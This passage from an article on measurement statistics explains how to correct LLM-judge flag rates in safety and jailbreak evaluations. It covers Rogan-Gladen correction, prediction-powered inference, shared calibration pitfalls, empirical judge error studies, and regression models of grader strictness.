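Here *q* is the flag rate on *n* responses, *p* is the corrected rate, *t* is the true-positive rate estimated from *m*₁ harmful responses, and *f* is the false-positive rate estimated from *m*₀ harmless responses. The formula divides by the square of Youden's J, so halving J quadruples the variance if the bracketed terms stay the same.

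Suppose the example judge flags 25% of 1,000 responses, and a person labels another 200 from the same source and finds 40 harmful. The corrected rate is 20%, with a 95% margin of error of 6.8 points. The person's 200 labels alone also give 20%, with a smaller margin of 5.5 points. Even an unlimited number of judge labels would only reduce the corrected rate's margin to 5.8 points.

The corrected rate is more precise than a rate estimated from the human labels alone only if the judge is quite accurate. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses must be right at least 85% of the time if half the responses are harmful, 93% if a tenth are, and 99% if one in a hundred is. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, met this condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier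 benchmark.

This is a serious problem for safety evaluations, where harm is often rare. At a true rate of 1%, the example judge's corrected rate would have a margin of about 6 points, nearly all of it due to uncertainty about false alarms. An estimate from 200 human labels alone would have a margin of about 1.4 points.

### Prediction-powered estimates

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also uses what they show directly about how common harm is. It starts with the judge's flag rate on the large set and subtracts the amount by which the judge's flag rate exceeded the human's on the calibration set. In the example, the judge flagged 50 of the 200 calibration responses and the person flagged 40, an excess of 5 points, so the estimate is 25% − 5%, or 20%.

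A tuned version, PPI++, starts with the human flag rate on the calibration set and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's flag rates on the two sets. The fraction is larger for better judges and zero for a useless one, in which case the estimate uses only the human labels.

| Method, with 200 human and 1,000 judge labels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---:|
| Human labels alone | 5.5 points |
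| Rogan-Gladen | 6.8 points |
| PPI | 5.3 points |
| Tuned PPI | 4.3 points |

To reach 4.3 points without a judge, the evaluator would need about 333 human labels, so the judge saves 133.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that, for yes/no labels, no standard method has a lower variance than optimally tuned PPI. They compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a tenth of the human votes for calibration. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate had widths of 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen, out of a possible 1, and 0.27 to 0.30 with tuned PPI. However, the 40 to 50 votes in each calibration set would alone have given an interval about 0.25 wide, so the judges, with J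 between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added little or no precision.

PPI's advantage disappears when the rate of harmful responses differs between the calibration set and the new responses. Suppose the evaluator uses the calibration set with 20% harmful responses to evaluate a model whose true rate is 1%. The judge flags 10.75% of that model's responses. PPI subtracts 5 points and gives 5.75%, and tuned PPI, with the fraction from the example, gives 12.4%. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 1% because it requires only that the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

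*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for when human labels are scarce. It estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but allows the error rates to vary only within a range that the calibration set makes plausible. This makes the estimated failure rate vary less from sample to sample, but biases it if the range is wrong. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of other methods that treat all responses alike, and up to about 30% lower when it also grouped responses by the judge's confidence.

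### One calibration set for several models

A judge calibrated on one model's responses can be used on other models' responses without recalibration only if it makes errors at the same rates on all of them. Reusing the calibration avoids collecting more human labels, which are expensive.

Suppose two models both have a true rate of 20%, but the judge's false-positive rate is 10% on the first and 16% on the second, perhaps because the second explains at length why it is refusing. The judge flags 25% of the first model's outputs and 29.8% of the second's. Correcting both rates with the first model's calibration gives 20% and 26.4%. This widens the gap, which is entirely judge error, from 4.8 to 6.4 percentage points.

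With shared calibration, the floor cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other, so the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. The correction therefore cannot reverse a gap that points the wrong way, and it enlarges the gap more when the judge is worse.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case on biology exam questions, where a judge marked two models' answers as right or wrong. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's.

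| Method, with Mistral Large as the judge | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned PPI, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing the raw gap by 0.38 gives the −33. Separate calibration removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Tuned PPI got the direction right but tripled the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

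Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J, and the difference between the two values, before trusting a shared calibration. A large difference is a clear warning, but a shared calibration can still mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared calibration gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points.

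Even an identical J can hide the problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example of two systems that both really produce undesirable output half the time. The judge is right on 80% of responses from each, but it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J | Reported rate |
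|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 0.60 | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 60% |

Neither accuracy nor J shows a difference, and a shared calibration would widen the gap from 14 points to 23, so the evaluator has to compare the true-positive and false-positive rates directly. Chouldechova and colleagues note that studies rarely report a judge's performance separately for each system, although researchers have seen judges make unusual numbers of mistakes on particular models. In one case, two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm.

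If the judge and the reference person follow different rules, the judge's error rates are likely to differ between models. Suppose the judge flags medical advice but not swearing, while the reference person flags swearing but not medical advice. On a model with 40% clearly harmful responses, 10% medical advice and 10% swearing, the judge has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%. A second model has 40% clearly harmful responses, 20% medical advice and no swearing, so the judge flags 60% of its responses. Correcting that figure with the first model's error rates gives 67%, though the reference person would flag only 40%.

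### How much safety judges' errors vary

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four safety judges with human labels on responses that four open models gave to adversarial requests. To find informative cases, the researchers first ran a separate judge and asked people to label only the responses it flagged. Of these 6,642 responses, people rated just 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches 78% to the harmful group, but its own counts show the reverse.)

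On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the HarmBench judge's accuracy on one kind of request was 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. Changing the threshold did not make the judges reliable. One judge's ROC AUC was only 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the kind of request, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

These figures come from responses that another judge had already misjudged or flagged, so they exclude most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. An evaluator therefore can't use these figures to correct a flag rate measured on all responses. The researchers instead multiply the flag rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people consider harmful. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses the judge missed. For the judge with rates of 85% and 10%, a flag rate of 25% would become 17%, although the true rate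 is 20%. Precision also falls as harm gets rarer. That judge's precision would drop from 68% at a true rate of 20% to 8% at a true rate of 1%.

The judges sometimes agreed with each other and were still wrong. For several of the requested behaviours, they were almost unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels. One judge was right on 54% of all responses but on only 17% of those that the other three all got wrong. The average of several judges' scores also didn't clearly track the human ratings, which is what one would expect if the judges share mistakes.

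False positives inflate the reported rate even more when evaluators draw many responses to each request and count a failure if the judge flags any of them. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, a model that never responds harmfully would appear to fail on 39% of requests if evaluators drew 50 responses to each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

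*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) gives a more favourable picture. (Jailbreaking means getting a model to comply with requests it is meant to refuse.) Mu tested six automatic evaluators on two sets of human-labelled responses. Five of the six used the same underlying language model, so differences in their results came mainly from their methods. The most accurate was JADES, which breaks a request into weighted sub-questions and scores how fully the response answers each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is, came second on both.

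The second set had 330 responses, none of them refusals, and people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. The published scores imply these counts for JADES and for JailbreakBench, which asks a model for a single overall verdict:

| | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flag rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human labels | 73 | 0 | 0 | 22.1% |
| JADES | 67 | 6 | 10 | 23.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 18 | 30 | 25.8% |

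JailbreakBench's flag rate looks acceptable only because its misses offset more than half of its false alarms. If 5% of responses were successful jailbreaks and the error rates stayed the same, the flag rate would be 8.3% with JADES and 14.9% with JailbreakBench. Both would need correcting, and a defence that brought the true rate down to 5% would look much less effective with JailbreakBench than with JADES.

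The HarmBench judge was right on 88.3% of Mu's first set, far above its results in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Mu's first set includes refusals, which probably explains part of the difference. The two studies also used different models and human labels. A judge's error rates on one set of responses are a poor guide to its error rates on another, so the calibration set should come from the responses that the evaluator wants to measure.

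Mu also points out that the evaluators define success differently, and that each set of labels came from researchers who had proposed one of the six evaluators. The developers of JADES built the first set, but JADES also ranked first on the second. For the first set, Mu counted "partially successful" responses as successes. Counting them as failures would have changed the human success rate and every evaluator's apparent errors.

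### Estimating strictness with a regression

Instead of correcting a judge towards one reference grader, an evaluator can estimate how strict every grader is. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose doing this with a regression, a statistical model that predicts each rating from who gave it and what they were rating. For harmful/harmless labels, a simple version is

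**log-odds of a flag = overall level + grader's strictness + tested model's effect + item's effect**

The odds of a flag are the chance of a flag divided by the chance of no flag. Adding a constant to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Suppose an average grader would flag 20% of model X's responses and 33% of model Y's. A strict grader has twice the average grader's odds of flagging a response, and a lenient grader has half.

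| | Average grader | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model X | 20% | 33% | 11% |
| Model Y | 33% | 50% | 20% |

If the strict grader rated only X and the lenient one only Y, the report would show 33% for X and 20% for Y, and the safer model would look worse. If each grader also rated some of the other model's responses, the regression could estimate the graders' strictness and recover the first column. Without any overlap, the regression can't separate the graders' strictness from the models' harmfulness.

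Dubois and colleagues also add a term for each combination of grader and tested model, which shows whether a judge favours responses from its own model family. Such a bias would give the judge different error rates on different models. Another term, for each combination of grader and question, shows whether graders disagree more on some questions than on others. If it used topics instead of questions, it could reveal that graders apply different rules, for example that one is strict only about medical advice. A term for each individual response couldn't distinguish such a rule from a slip without repeat labels.

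The regression can also show how much of the disagreement comes from some graders being stricter than others. In an example with simulated scores from 1 to 10, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, meaning the graders agreed less than chance would predict. The regression showed that the human graders consistently scored higher than the model graders, but that graders hardly differed in how they treated particular questions. Alpha rose substantially when Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average strictness from the scores. Anyone who set a ceiling from the original alpha would have mistaken this correctable difference for a limit on how well any judge could do.

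The paper tests its method only on simulated data, which shows that the method can recover patterns built into the data. Real graders may not differ by a constant amount on the log-odds scale. The "average grader" also depends on who is on the panel. If strict graders flag the worst 60% of outputs and lenient graders flag the worst 40%, an evaluator can publish both rates, with the definition of harm behind each, instead of a rate for the average grader.
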